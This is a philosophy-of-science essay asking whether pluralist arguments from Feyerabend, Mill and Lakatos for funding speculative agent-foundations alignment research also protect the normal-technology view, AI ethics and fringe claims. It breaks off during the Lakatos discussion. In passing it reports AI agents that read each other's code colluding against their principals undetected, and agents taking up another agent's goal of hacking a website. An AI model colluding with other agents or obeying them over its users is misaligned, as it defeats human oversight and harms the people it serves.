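# Whether pluralist defenses of speculative AI risk research equally shield its rivals and critics

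## The defense, the rivals and the test of consistency

AI alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. Many alignment researchers run experiments on existing language models. Others study systems more capable than any that exist, using mostly mathematics and conceptual argument. Critics have asked why this speculative work should keep its funding and standing without experimental results. One answer from the philosophy of science is that a young field does best when many theories develop side by side, and that demanding results too early will eliminate good theories along with bad ones.

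The pluralist defense is not specific to AI risk. It is also available to people who expect AI to be an ordinary technology, people who think AI's current harms deserve the attention instead, and people with theories of machine minds that almost nobody takes seriously. If the argument is good, it may be good for all of them, and an alignment researcher who relies on it may owe them the same patience.

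### Agent foundations and the demand for experiments

The speculative work at issue is mainly agent foundations, which is mathematical and conceptual research on what goal-directed reasoners are, done largely without experiments on existing AI systems. The field is small. The Shallow Review, a 2025 survey of AI safety research, lists ten papers under that name. It still produces new mathematics, though. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), for instance, proves that a predictor can reason consistently about a world containing other agents that use the same predictor.

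In *Math for AI safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) uses one of the field's easily stated questions to recruit other mathematicians: can two programs that read each other's source code cooperate? The programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If the game is played once and the players cannot inspect each other, each player's best move is to defect. If each player is a program that receives the other's code before it moves, a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself can achieve mutual cooperation with that copy. But it defects against a program that behaves identically and differs by one space in the code.

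FairBot does better. It cooperates if and only if it can find a proof, in the standard axioms of arithmetic (Peano Arithmetic, or PA), that its opponent cooperates with it. Two FairBots seem to face an endless regress, each waiting to prove something about the other. A result from mathematical logic, Löb's theorem, cuts it short. Write □φ for "PA contains a proof of φ". The theorem runs:

If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

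By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ whenever it proves "if φ has a proof, then φ is true". Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If φ has a proof, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates and will therefore cooperate, which makes φ true. PA can prove this conditional, so it proves φ, and both programs cooperate. Levine credits the result to Barász, Christiano and four co-authors. If PA proves only true statements about the programs, FairBot also never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

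AI agents have begun to transact with one another, and Levine thinks games of this kind are a natural way to model this. He also warns that agents that are transparent to each other might collude against the people they work for, in ways those people could not match or detect.

Nobody disputes the theorem, but a critic can dispute whether any AI system people build will resemble a program that searches for proofs in arithmetic. Current agents run on neural networks whose workings their engineers often cannot follow, and it is far from obvious that one such network could prove anything useful about another by inspecting it. A critic with these doubts can make the empirical demand, which is that a line of research must show experimental results or testable predictions to keep its standing or funding.

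Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, rejects the demand outright. He finds it hard even to think how an experiment would bear on his work, and compares the question to asking why he hasn't soldered a prototype. In the most popular comment under his post, an anonymous writer argues that for every mathematical model that captures a real system, vastly more look just as elegant and fail, and that only data can tell them apart. Humans and language models are both available for testing. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, the commenter asks, why trust it about future machines, and why should its practitioners get "any money or status in the AI safety community"?

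Another commenter answered with a list of ideas that began in pure thought, including Einstein's on simultaneity and Turing's on computation, and added that most experiments are discarded too. The critic replied that such ideas succeeded because scientists later tested them hard. Both sides can therefore agree that a research line needs evidence eventually, but they disagree about whether it may run for years without any.

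History gives the critics some support, at least according to *Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022). The essay grants that nobody could safely experiment on a machine with human-level general intelligence, but argues that a solution worked out in advance is still very unlikely, because most fields have made little progress without a steady supply of new evidence. Altair replies that powerful agents do not exist, so there is nothing to test. He wrote that in August 2025, and it is somewhat dated now. By May 2026, Levine reports, AI systems succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person sixteen hours. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took up the goal, supplied by another AI agent, of hacking the website Hugging Face. Altair could still say that these systems don't show the phenomenon he studies, but he would now have to explain why.

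### Two defenses, and which one invites the charge

A direct defense of a research line holds that the line is right, or that it alone addresses the real problem. Most of Altair's post is a direct defense, because he thinks people have to do this research to get a good future. *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change*, a statement of one group's strategy, is another. It presents alignment as a very narrow target and agent foundations as the attempt to define a coherent target in mathematics. Someone who argues this way owes rivals only a fair hearing. If agent foundations deserves money because it is correct, that gives no reason to fund a view that contradicts it.

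A pluralist defense holds that a field does better with many competing lines, whichever of them is right. Spelled out, it needs four premises.

1. The field is young, and nobody knows yet which approaches will work.
2. A field in that state learns more from several competing lines than from one that everybody settles on early.
3. Some good lines yield experimental results only late, so an early empirical demand would end them along with the bad ones.
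4. Agent foundations is one of the competing lines, and may be one of the slow ones.

The conclusion is that agent foundations should keep its standing and some funding without yet having to meet the demand for empirical evidence. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend gave the boldest version of this kind of reasoning.

The premise that alignment is a young field is less secure than its frequent repetition suggests. Defenders usually call alignment "pre-paradigmatic", Thomas Kuhn's term for sciences that have not yet settled on shared theories and methods. In a comment on *Paradigm-building from first principles*, an alignment researcher who reads widely outside the effective altruist and rationalist communities reports seeing this claim almost only on those communities' own forums. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Values in science and AI alignment research*, considers at least some strands of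 experimental alignment research unified enough for philosophers of science to study. A field can have a fairly settled experimental wing and an unsettled theoretical one, but a defender would then have to argue that agent foundations in particular is young, and a critic may dispute that after a decade or so of work.

Adam Shimi's essay *When do we want all our research eggs in the same paradigm* considers the value of pursuing many lines of research. It draws on the historian Hasok Chang's account of nineteenth-century electrochemistry, where several imperfect systems survived together and Svante Arrhenius later combined elements of three of them. Shimi also lists successes achieved without much variety of approach, such as Newtonian mechanics and the reconstruction of dead languages. In a companion piece, *No one-size-fit-all epistemic strategy*, he complains that philosophers of science,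 Feyerabend included, look for universal rules, even though a strategy that works in one field may fail in another. The claim that many lines of research are valuable therefore needs an argument specific to alignment, which the history of chemistry alone can't supply.

Shimi's more important contribution here is to separate four levels at which research can vary: the methods one researcher uses, the approaches to a problem, the ways of making the problem precise, and the problem itself. He expects variety to help most in approaches and in ways of making the problem precise. He is doubtful about variety in the problem itself, because researchers with several problems to choose from will drift to the easy ones, and he thinks alignment researchers actually have to solve the problem.

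If he is right, pluralism covers agent foundations and its competitors within alignment, but not people who deny that alignment is the central problem. This position is coherent and would answer the charge of inconsistency. But the restriction works only if alignment is the right problem, and arguing that it is would be a direct defense. A critic who doubts this has no reason to accept the boundary, and a defender who draws it can no longer claim to be arguing from the health of inquiry, whichever view is right.

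Altair's own appeal to variety is narrow. In a footnote he writes that AI safety needs "a million different people doing a million different jobs", and that agent foundations is one of the jobs. Jobs complement each other, whereas rival theories imply that somebody is wasting their time. His argument for dividing labor among people who agree on the task doesn't defend someone who thinks the task is mistaken, and isn't meant to.

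The charge of inconsistency therefore applies only to people who use the pluralist defense in its general form. Many defenders will ask for support because the work is vital, then appeal to the virtues of open inquiry when somebody challenges that claim. They are free to use both arguments, but the second commits them to extending the same defense to their rivals and critics, even if they use it only as a fallback.

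### Three candidates for the same protection

The normal-technology view, held by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is that AI will spread as earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity did, and that societies can govern it in much the same way. They set it out in *AI as normal technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, as a description of current AI, a prediction and a prescription. They expect transformative effects to take decades. They say they are stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* contrasts it with the worldview of people who expect superintelligence, and adds that contradictory worldviews can each seem almost tautological to the people who hold them. This section treats the view as a forecast with a policy attached. Its main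 forecast, like the concerns behind agent foundations, is about a future that nobody can yet observe.

AI ethics is research and advocacy centered on present harms of AI such as discrimination, labor exploitation, surveillance and concentrated power. It has a different history from AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces AI safety in part to Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on existential risk, and AI ethics to longer traditions of studying what algorithms do to societies, which gained momentum once deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harm. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) also treats the two as distinct intellectual traditions. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,555 papers from the two fields and found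 that concerns such as people's lack of recourse against automated decisions belong mostly to the ethics side. They found the same for participatory methods, in which researchers work with the people a system affects.

AI ethics is thus a set of priorities and methods, and much of it doesn't compete with agent foundations as a theory. It also needs little defense against the demand for empirical evidence, since it has deployed systems to study. It does compete for attention and money, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the divide in those terms. They also make a pluralist point that already covers both sides when they remark that forcing the communities together might have a downside, because separate communities can pursue independent lines of inquiry.

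Fringe claims are claims about AI that nearly all researchers in every camp reject or ignore. They could include a belief that chatbots relay messages from the dead, a two-page proof that no program can ever deceive its user, and a sound idea in an unreadable manuscript. All three would qualify because the category depends only on how researchers respond, not on why. Philosophers who defend pluralism generally don't mean to admit every view. Ross (2025), a doctoral thesis, places pluralism between monism, the view that only one approach to a phenomenon is correct, and relativism, the view that science has little or no objectivity or success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) traces the program to frustration with attempts to unify the sciences, given how varied scientific practice is. That variety is among working scientists, so it doesn't settle how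 much consideration, if any, the two-page proof should get.

The defense depends heavily on the premise that agent foundations is "one of the competing lines", so it needs a criterion for which claims count as competing lines. A criterion of experimental success may exclude agent foundations too, but if a claim only needs an advocate, every fringe claim qualifies.

### Working on a theory, believing it, acting on it

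"Protection" can apply to pursuing a theory, accepting it or using it to make policy. In the case of cooperating programs, a mathematician who spends a year working out how long FairBot must search before it cooperates is pursuing the theory. Someone who concludes that real AI agents with access to each other's code will cooperate, or collude, has accepted it. A regulator who forbids companies to let their agents read each other's code is using it to make policy. The mathematician needs only a reason to think the question might be worth the effort, but the regulator needs a much stronger justification because a mistake would harm other people.

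Following the philosopher Kevin Elliott, Dung similarly distinguishes steering science (choosing what to study), doing science (which includes justifying hypotheses) and using science (for instance, to make policy). He also takes up Heather Douglas's argument from inductive risk, which holds that how much evidence researchers should demand before they accept a hypothesis depends partly on whether a false positive or a false negative would do more harm. Dung applies this to experimental alignment research and sets mathematical work aside, but the reasoning applies more broadly. It also explains why setting a high standard of evidence for policy and a low one for pursuing research need not be a double standard.

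Letting the mathematician pursue an idea costs almost nothing, but paying the mathematician's salary means not paying someone else's. The commenter who asked about money and status was objecting to the salary.

### The test

To test for consistency, we take each premise that protects speculative alignment work, substitute a candidate for agent foundations, and check whether the premise still holds. If it does, we then check whether it supports pursuing the candidate, accepting it or using it in policy.

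The defense may not help every rival equally. The premise that good research may take a long time to show results plausibly helps the normal-technology view, which is a forecast about the coming decades, but it does little for AI ethics, which can show results now. The premise that a field learns more from several lines of research than from one might help AI ethics a great deal, but only if the field is broad enough to include more than alignment.

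None of the four premises justifies basing policy on any side's research. A foundation can fund two research programs that contradict each other, but a legislature has to choose between contradictory policies. Levine mentions a bill in the British House of Commons that would ban superintelligence, while Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic interventions would make matters much worse if AI is a normal technology. An argument for keeping many views alive doesn't help lawmakers choose between these two positions.

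One can settle whether the argument is symmetric by checking its premises. To find out whether its users apply it symmetrically, one has to look at what they write about rivals, whom they fund and what they allow on their forums. People may apply a general argument selectively, which doesn't refute it, and people who are generous to everyone may make a narrow argument. Altair calls experimental work on current models "great", but this is weak evidence about how he would treat people who don't think AI safety is the problem to work on, because the researchers he is praising do.

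## What Feyerabend's argument for many theories protects

Defenders of agent foundations usually argue that it deserves patience because alignment is a young field. The Austrian philosopher Paul Feyerabend (1924–1994) had an argument that doesn't depend on the field being young. He wanted scientists to invent rivals even to old, well-confirmed theories, because he thought some of the evidence against a theory comes to light only after somebody has worked out an alternative.

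### The consistency condition

In *Against Method*, Feyerabend (1993; first edition 1975) attacks the consistency condition, a rule that new hypotheses must agree with the theories scientists already accept. Some of the best theories in physics break this rule. Newton's theory of gravitation contradicts Galileo's law that falling bodies have constant acceleration, because it implies that acceleration decreases with distance from the center of the Earth. Between the foot and the top of a 100-meter tower, the difference is about three parts in 100,000, far too small for Galileo to have measured. Anyone who enforced the consistency condition would have had to reject Newton's theory because it disagreed with Galileo's law.

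Suppose an accepted theory fits a finite set of observations to within some margin of error. A second theory may contradict it about things nobody has observed, yet differ from it by less than that margin on those observations. The observations then support both theories, so they give no reason to exclude the second. The consistency condition excludes it anyway, merely because it came later.

A defender of the condition can grant all this and still object that multiplying theories is a poor use of scientists' time. They have to learn each new theory and rewrite the textbooks, and the result has no more evidence behind it than the old theory. Progress comes from new facts, the defender argues, so scientists should test the accepted theory against as many facts as they can and look for a replacement when it fails.

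Feyerabend thinks this reply would be sound if the facts that could count against a theory were available whether or not anyone was considering an alternative. He calls that assumption the autonomy principle and uses Brownian motion to show it can be false.

### How a rival theory exposed the second law

Microscopic grains suspended in water never stop jiggling. Each grain loses energy to friction with the water and regains it from the water's heat. This violates the second law of thermodynamics as physicists first stated it, under which no device can draw heat from surroundings at a single temperature and turn all of it into motion. Nobody can run an engine on the jiggling, and a statistical version of the law still holds.

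A physicist with only the strict law and a microscope could not have shown this. According to Feyerabend, the physicist would have had to measure the grain's exact path to calculate its changes in kinetic energy and the work it did against the water's resistance, then measure the heat flowing out of the surrounding water and show that the two amounts balanced. Neither measurement is possible with the precision required.

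The kinetic theory, which holds that heat is the motion of molecules, offered a way around the problem. It contradicts the strict law, because on this theory heat only tends, overwhelmingly, to behave as the law requires. In 1905 Einstein used it to calculate how far a suspended grain should wander. Along any one direction,

⟨x²⟩ = 2Dt, with D = kT / (6πηr).

Here ⟨x²⟩ is the average squared displacement after time t, T is the absolute temperature, η is the viscosity of the liquid, r is the radius of the grain, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to the energy of molecules. For a grain one micrometer across in water at room temperature, the formula gives a typical displacement of about seven micrometers in a minute, and twice that in four minutes. An experimenter can check this with a microscope, a watch and a large number of grains, without measuring any heat. The chemist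 Theodor Svedberg and the physicist Jean Perrin did experiments of this kind, using the theory to decide what to look for.

Feyerabend admits that nobody can know whether physicists would have seen the relevance of Brownian motion without the kinetic theory. He guesses that they would have treated it as an oddity, as they did the strange effects reported by the physicist Felix Ehrenhaft. (He had seen that happen up close; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend* records that he worked as Ehrenhaft's assistant in 1949.) But he is sure that they could not have refuted the law directly.

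Chang (2024), in *Feyerabend and Kuhn on Monism and Pluralism*, says one could dispute the details of this history but finds the general point clear and plausible. The point is modest, since one case shows that the autonomy principle can fail but not how often. The kinetic theory was useful because it was exact enough to predict a distance, whereas a vague suspicion that heat might be something else would have exposed nothing.

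For agent foundations, this protection comes with an obligation. Researchers have a reason to continue before they have results, since some results may be out of reach unless someone develops their theory. But the reason to tolerate the theory is that it may lead to tests. In letters to the historian Thomas Kuhn in the early 1960s, which Chang discusses, Feyerabend excluded views that are "not about the world at all, but interesting fairy tales" and ruled out moves that make a hypothesis harder to test. So someone who appeals to Brownian motion to defend work on FairBot, the program that cooperates when it can prove its opponent will cooperate, should expect the theory to eventually help someone find a fact about real agents that others would have missed.

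### Why proliferation needs tenacity

Proliferation is Feyerabend's principle that scientists should invent and develop theories that conflict with accepted ones. It would achieve little on its own, because a new theory usually begins with fewer results than the old one and more facts it can't explain. If scientists drop every new theory at its first failure, none will last long enough to yield a calculation like Einstein's. So Feyerabend adds tenacity, the principle that scientists may keep and develop a theory despite evidence against it.

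The kinetic theory needed this kind of patience. For decades it gave wrong values for the specific heats of common gases, and around 1900 several eminent scientists still doubted that atoms existed. If its supporters had abandoned it when its predictions failed, Einstein could not have used it.

Oliveira (2021), in *The Cosmological Divergent Proliferation in Feyerabend’s Pluralism*, argues that the principles of proliferation and tenacity always go together, and quotes Feyerabend's definitions from his 1970 essay "Consolations for the Specialist". Proliferation means that nobody needs to suppress "even the most outlandish product of the human brain". Tenacity means that people may keep their ideas, but must also work "to develop them further, to raise them with the help of criticism".

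Shaw (2018), in *A Pluralism Worth Having*, also understands Feyerabend's pluralism as the combination of proliferation and tenacity, and reads it as an account of which theories to pursue. A physicist in 1890 could spend a career on the kinetic theory without believing it, and a government could ignore it. Shaw thinks economic and social considerations can limit how much proliferation and tenacity a community takes on. An argument for paying researchers needs such a limit, because a foundation can't pay everyone whose theory might one day expose a hidden fact.

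People whose views are threatened by a new theory can also appeal to tenacity. If agent foundations researchers may keep going despite the objection that modern AI looks nothing like a proof-searching program, normal-technology authors may keep their forecast after a year in which AI moved faster than they expected. Feyerabend thought scientists generally abandon theories "long before they have had an opportunity to show their virtues", but he gave no rule for when they should abandon them.

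### The beneficiary depends on the setting

Feyerabend's argument protects the rivals of whichever view is dominant, regardless of what either side believes. Applying it to AI requires knowing which view is dominant, and this differs from place to place. A rough way to find out is to ask what newcomers must agree with to be taken seriously.

Which view is in the minority in alignment research depends on the question. Experiments on existing language models are the dominant method, and agent foundations is a small rival. But most people in the field, including agent foundations researchers, assume that advanced AI could escape its designers' control with terrible results, and there the normal-technology view is the minority view. If pluralism obliges experimentalists to listen to Altair, it also obliges both Altair and the experimentalists to listen to Narayanan and Kapoor.

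The dominant practice in machine learning is to train neural networks and compare their scores on shared tests. Agent foundations differs greatly from this, as does much of AI ethics, particularly research that works with the people a system affects instead of measuring the system's performance. The normal-technology view conflicts very little with this practice, since an engineer can train models and still expect them to spread about as slowly as electricity did. The view therefore needs less protection here, except perhaps in companies whose leaders expect something far more dramatic.

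It is harder to name one accepted theory in public policy. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places strict requirements on systems that screen job applicants or score people's credit, which are typical concerns of AI ethics. It also gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models extra duties because of what it calls systemic risk, which is closer to AI safety. It does both through product regulation, much as a normal-technology author would expect.

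Each camp is an outsider in some setting and will naturally prefer to cite that setting when it argues for tolerance. Agent foundations researchers have a good case for tolerance when they face a machine learning department, but their critics have the same case on an alignment forum that those researchers moderate.

According to Feyerabend, when a theory succeeds, its doubtful points harden into slogans, and its opponents have to state their objections in terms that presuppose what they are contesting, so they appear to be quibbling. Suppose someone on an alignment forum asks an author who sees AI as a normal technology in what year superintelligence will arrive. Naming any year concedes that it will arrive, and declining to name one looks evasive. An agent foundations researcher is in much the same position when a reviewer asks for benchmark scores.

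This needn't require every group to make room for its opponents. Chang points out that Feyerabend respected the autonomy of different traditions, and that a tradition is often single-minded internally. Chang accepts this local single-mindedness but recommends that traditions also interact. On that view, an alignment workshop may devote all its sessions to alignment, but a funder that supports the whole study of AI's future has less excuse for hearing from only one side.

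### Madmen, myths and "anything goes"

Feyerabend was willing to take alternatives from almost anywhere. Lloyd, in *The Anachronistic Anarchist*, quotes the first edition of *Against Method*, where Feyerabend suggests importing them from religion, from mythology, from "the ideas of incompetents, or the ramblings of madmen". In the book he also imagines a scientist who keeps the Genesis creation story, elaborates it, and uses it to measure the success of the theory of evolution. When the philosopher Mary Hesse asked whether science should then look for criticism in voodoo, he answered that people use voodoo as a byword for confusion without knowing anything about it, and that studying it could enrich physiology. Ambrosio and Kidd, in *Pseudoscience after Feyerabend*, say he also famously defended astrology, witchcraft and traditional Chinese medicine.

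Feyerabend's reason in the Genesis example is that people who grew up with an assumption may not notice it until they meet a view that lacks it. The claim that chatbots relay messages from the dead could serve this purpose if it led a researcher to ask what establishes where a chatbot's words come from. Nobody would need to believe the claim for it to be useful in this way. Feyerabend also often pointed out that people had thought the idea of a moving Earth ridiculous for centuries before Copernicus revived it.

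The Brownian motion case shows that a rival theory developed in detail can expose facts that would otherwise stay hidden. It doesn't establish the further claim that any idea can improve knowledge. That claim may be true, but it gives nobody a reason to spend a year on one idea instead of another. A fringe theorist who cites it has shown only that their idea might improve knowledge, and the same is true of every other fringe theorist's idea.

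Many readers take the slogan "anything goes" as Feyerabend's answer to this problem, and they disagree about whether he meant it. The first chapter of Against Method presents it as the only principle that one can defend in all circumstances. In a preface dated 1987 he denies that it is a principle of his and calls it "the terrified exclamation of a rationalist who takes a closer look at history". The slogan is a joke about a rationalist who wants a rule of method without exceptions. Every rule with any content has had a profitable exception in history, so the rationalist can keep only a rule that forbids nothing.

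Lloyd's quotations from the first edition are evidence that Feyerabend didn't invent the joke later, after hostile reviews had hurt him badly. In that edition he already compared the anarchist to an undercover agent who plays the game of reason in order to undercut its authority. In the third edition he says outright that he doesn't want to replace one set of general rules with another. Trubody (2025), in *Find Men*, pairs him with the physicist Richard Feynman as a thinker who saw the limits of prescribing methods to scientists.

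Treating "anything goes" as a joke risks stripping Feyerabend's argument of its force. Lloyd insists that he was saying how science should proceed, as well as how it had, and Chang warns against taking the slogan as relativism without value judgments. These readings are compatible if Feyerabend was advising scientists that every rule has limits and that they should expect to find cases where breaking it helps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also takes the slogan to mean that all methodological rules have limited validity.

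If "anything goes" is a principle, it equally covers agent foundations and the two-page proof that no program can deceive its user, so it doesn't help us choose between them. If it is a joke, the empirical demand has exceptions, as every rule does, but a defender of agent foundations still has to show that agent foundations is one of them.

Feyerabend also allows an exception to tolerance. He says a time may come when it is wise to defend the rules of reason to the exclusion of everything else, though he didn't think he was living in such a time. An alignment researcher who believes that AI may soon kill everyone could reasonably reply that the time has come, but that reply gives up the pluralist defense.

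### From science to society, with Mill's help

In the early 1960s, Feyerabend's argument for many theories was about making science better. Tsou, in *Feyerabend’s Realism and Expansion of Pluralism in the 1970s*, traces how it became an argument about society. Until about 1966, Feyerabend assumed that testability separates scientific theories from others. He thought a myth could help scientists criticize a theory but contained no knowledge of its own. He then dropped the testability criterion and began to treat myths and religions as full alternatives to science. In private letters in December 1967, he broke with the school of his former mentor Karl Popper, who held that science advances when scientists try to refute their own theories.

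The other influence was John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which, by Tsou's account, Feyerabend read around 1968 or 1969 and first discussed in print in 1970. Mill argues that a suppressed opinion may be true, or partly true, and that even a true opinion becomes dead dogma if nobody contests it. These points apply to science fairly easily. But Mill also valued variety because it allows people to develop as individuals, and Feyerabend adopted this view too. Oliveira quotes him, following Mill, describing proliferation as the solution to "a problem of life". Other scholars date the social phase of his work from his 1978 book *Science in a Free Society*. Tsou's earlier date fits the publications better, and it implies that *Against Method* already mixes arguments about truth with arguments about individual development.

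In 1962, Feyerabend defended theories because they might allow tests that nobody could otherwise carry out. By the late 1970s, he thought a tradition deserved protection because people lived by it, whether or not it was useful to physicists.

AI ethics gains the most from the change. Feyerabend's later argument says that the public should take part in decisions wherever scientists' work affects them. Residents who object to face-recognition cameras on their street have no rival theory of AI to offer, so the Brownian motion argument does little for them. The later argument still gives them a say, and it fits the participatory methods that AI ethics already uses.

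Feyerabend's argument protects agent foundations less than one might expect. Researchers in the field might want to quote the third edition, where he argues that nobody may refuse money to a project simply because its procedure is unscientific, since no procedure guarantees success. He compares scientists to architects, whose buildings can be judged only when they are finished and have stood up or fallen down. This would defeat the demand for early experimental results. But Feyerabend then infers that scientists are no better than anybody else at weighing scientific promises, and that a democracy must put research programs under public control. A researcher who uses the first part of this argument to reject that demand can't then ask a foundation to defer to experts on which mathematics looks promising.

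The same applies to experts in any camp who advise governments. In *Against Expertise*, Brown treats the 1978 book's claim that free societies should give scientific experts no special authority as a serious challenge to philosophers who think expert judgment is indispensable. Feyerabend later regretted the book. In his last preface to *Against Method*, he says he is no populist and makes the milder claim that non-experts often know more than experts and should therefore be consulted.

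### Cranks and respectable thinkers

In his 1964 essay "Realism and Instrumentalism", Feyerabend distinguishes the crank from the respectable thinker by the research each does after adopting a view, not by the content of the view. The crank is content to defend the view in its original, undeveloped form. He doesn't test it on cases that seem to favor his opponents, and may not admit that there is a problem. The respectable thinker works out the details, knows the difficulties and the general state of knowledge, and takes objections seriously.

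This standard applies to how people behave, so it can't permanently rule out a theory. Even if a view's best-known supporters are cranks, someone else may still take it up and do better. The standard also applies regardless of credentials, so a professor who ignores every objection is a crank in this sense and an amateur who answers them isn't.

An agent foundations researcher may pass Feyerabend's test without running any experiments. The original result about FairBot assumes that it can search for a proof without a time limit, which real programs can't do. Someone who works out what happens when the search has to stop is developing the idea and facing one of its difficulties. The harder objection is that current AI agents are neural networks that don't search for proofs. A researcher might answer by identifying a property that neural networks and proof-searching programs could share, or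 by conceding that the theorem applies only to systems nobody has built yet. Altair's reply that powerful agents don't exist yet also passes, as long as he revises it when AI agents improve.

The speed of progress creates the awkward cases for normal-technology authors. Narayanan and Kapoor followed their first essay with a guide that develops the view and compares it with its main rival, which is the opposite of what a crank does. The risk, which they noticed themselves, is that a worldview can come to seem almost tautological. Authors who compare AI to electricity should be able to say what rate of adoption, or what kind of accident, would count against the comparison, and they have stopped testing it if they explain every surprise by saying that diffusion takes time.

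The same person can be a respectable thinker on one subject and a crank on another. An AI ethics scholar who documents how a hiring system treats women easily counts as a respectable thinker on that subject, because the study itself examines a case. The scholar might also make a broader claim, such as that attention to future catastrophes takes money away from present harms. This may be correct, but somebody has to check what funders would otherwise have done. A scholar who treats a request to check as an insult to the victims is behaving like a crank about that claim, however good the hiring study is.

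Someone might post a two-page proof that no program can ever deceive its user, and a critic might answer with a one-line program that prints "your file has been deleted" and deletes nothing. If the author replies that deception requires an intention, defines intention for programs, and tries to prove the narrower claim, he has begun to do research, even though the new proof may well fail too. If he reposts the same proof unchanged, he is a crank. Nearly all researchers may ignore him in both cases, so being on the fringe is different from being a crank.

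The distinction has weaknesses. Somebody has to be paid to read the two pages, and developing an idea costs money too. A salaried researcher can spend three years on objections, while an outsider with a night job may have an equally good idea but only a first draft. If funders support only people who have already developed their views, they will tend to support people who have already had funding. The distinction also doesn't separate true ideas from false ones, since a crank can have a sound idea and present it in an unreadable manuscript.

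### Whether the limit survived

*Against Method* can seem to abandon the line Feyerabend had drawn. He is willing to take alternatives from "the fantasies of cranks" and invites everyone into the contest, including "truth-freaks and liars". The magazine The Philosopher quotes an even stronger remark, that a truth that reigns without checks is a tyrant and "any falsehood" that helps overthrow it is welcome.

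The line about cranks is easy to reconcile with the 1964 essay, because it concerns where ideas come from. A respectable thinker can take an idea from a crank and do the work that the crank neglected. Liars are harder to reconcile with the essay, since someone who lies about the evidence is hardly facing the difficulties it poses. Galileo, Feyerabend's favorite scientist, raises the same problem. In Feyerabend's account, he took on the strongest argument against a moving Earth, that a stone dropped from a tower lands at its foot instead of being left behind. He answered that the stone shares the Earth's motion. But he also concealed how much he was changing, and promoted the telescope without a theory of why anyone should trust it. Feyerabend approved of this Galileo, who did the work that the 1964 essay demands but was less than candid about it.

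After 1967 Feyerabend no longer believed in strict rules, so the distinction could not have remained one, but he kept its substance. Under his 1970 definition of tenacity, people should develop the ideas they keep and improve them through criticism. In the third edition of *Against Method* he still tells scientists to improve defeated views rather than discard them. He adds in the preface that once the word "scientific" no longer excludes anything, "we have to look at matters in detail", project by project. A funder who did so would ask much the same questions Feyerabend asked in the 1964 essay.

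Feyerabend mostly drops this limit in his politics. People don't have to answer objections to keep their tradition's customs, and residents can complain about a camera without studying computer vision. A family who believe that a chatbot passes on their grandmother's messages may go on believing it, and an alignment researcher is equally free to think about FairBot in their own time. These freedoms don't entitle anyone to a salary, and anyone who wants one, whichever camp they are in, still has to say what they have done about the difficulties.

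## Other arguments for tolerating speculative work, and how far each extends

Someone who finds Feyerabend too permissive can still defend agent foundations on other grounds. A funder may want to hedge because nobody knows which approach will work. Young research programs may need time, and nobody can run experiments on systems that don't exist yet. The stakes may also be too high to leave a plausible idea untried. These arguments differ in how much they also support people who think the research is a mistake.

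### Hedging

Nobody has a full solution to the alignment problem, and in 2022 Adam Shimi gave this as a reason for wanting many more people to attack it from different angles. The general argument has three premises.

1. Several approaches might succeed, and nobody can tell which.
2. They would fail for different reasons, so one can work where another doesn't.
3. The first few researchers on a neglected approach usually add more than the same number joining a crowded one.

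A funder should therefore divide its money among several approaches, including some that will probably fail. If one approach has a 30% chance of working and another has an independent 10% chance, backing both gives a 37% chance that at least one works. Formal models can refine the split.

Hedging requires a shared measure of success. A funder whose only aim is to keep advanced AI under control can hedge between agent foundations and experiments on language models. The normal-technology view implies that this aim deserves less money, so it isn't another way to achieve it. The funder can include that view by adopting a broader aim, such as making AI turn out well, and hedging over what the main danger is. A funder who gives the normal-technology view even a 20% chance of being right then has good reason to pay for some research on how hospitals and banks adopt AI.

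The broader aim also supports work on AI ethics, though "hedging" is a poor description of that case. A funder who pays for a study of a discriminatory hiring system is uncertain about priorities, not about whether discrimination exists. Someone who doesn't know how to weigh present victims against future ones can reasonably support work on both.

The argument that speculative work deserves support because it might be true gives fringe claims very little protection. Each has some chance of being true, but so do thousands of others, and a reviewer who spends an afternoon on one can't spend it on a likelier one. A critic may object that the people who estimate these chances belong to a camp and will rate their rivals' claims as unlikely. The best reply is that a funder can collect estimates from several camps and give each some weight, though someone still has to decide which groups count as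 camps.

### Leniency toward young programs

The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), Feyerabend's friend and intellectual opponent, wanted a way to distinguish good science from bad without rejecting new ideas too early. He judged research programs instead of single theories. A program has a hard core of assumptions that its researchers refuse to give up, and a belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they are willing to change. For example, when a planet strays from its predicted orbit, a Newtonian keeps the law of gravitation and looks for an unseen planet nearby.

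Lakatos called a program progressive if its successive versions predict facts that nobody expected and some of the predictions come true. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which reappeared after both men had died. A program is degenerating if its researchers only adjust it to facts they already know. Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, a radio talk, adds that a program may need decades to become progressive and that critics should be lenient in the meantime. His argument comes to this:

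1. A new program usually starts behind its established rival and may take decades to predict anything new.
2. Critics who judged it against that rival immediately would end good programs along with bad ones.
3. This program is young, and if the rival didn't exist, its development so far would count as progress.

Other researchers should therefore shelter it for a time.

Lakatos allows a young program decades to develop, but only if it meets a condition about progress. In his long essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), he argues that such a program deserves to be "sheltered for a while from a powerful established rival" only as long as one can reconstruct its history as progressive. He also sympathizes with the physicist working in a successful program who has to put up with "a proliferation of vague metaphysical theories".

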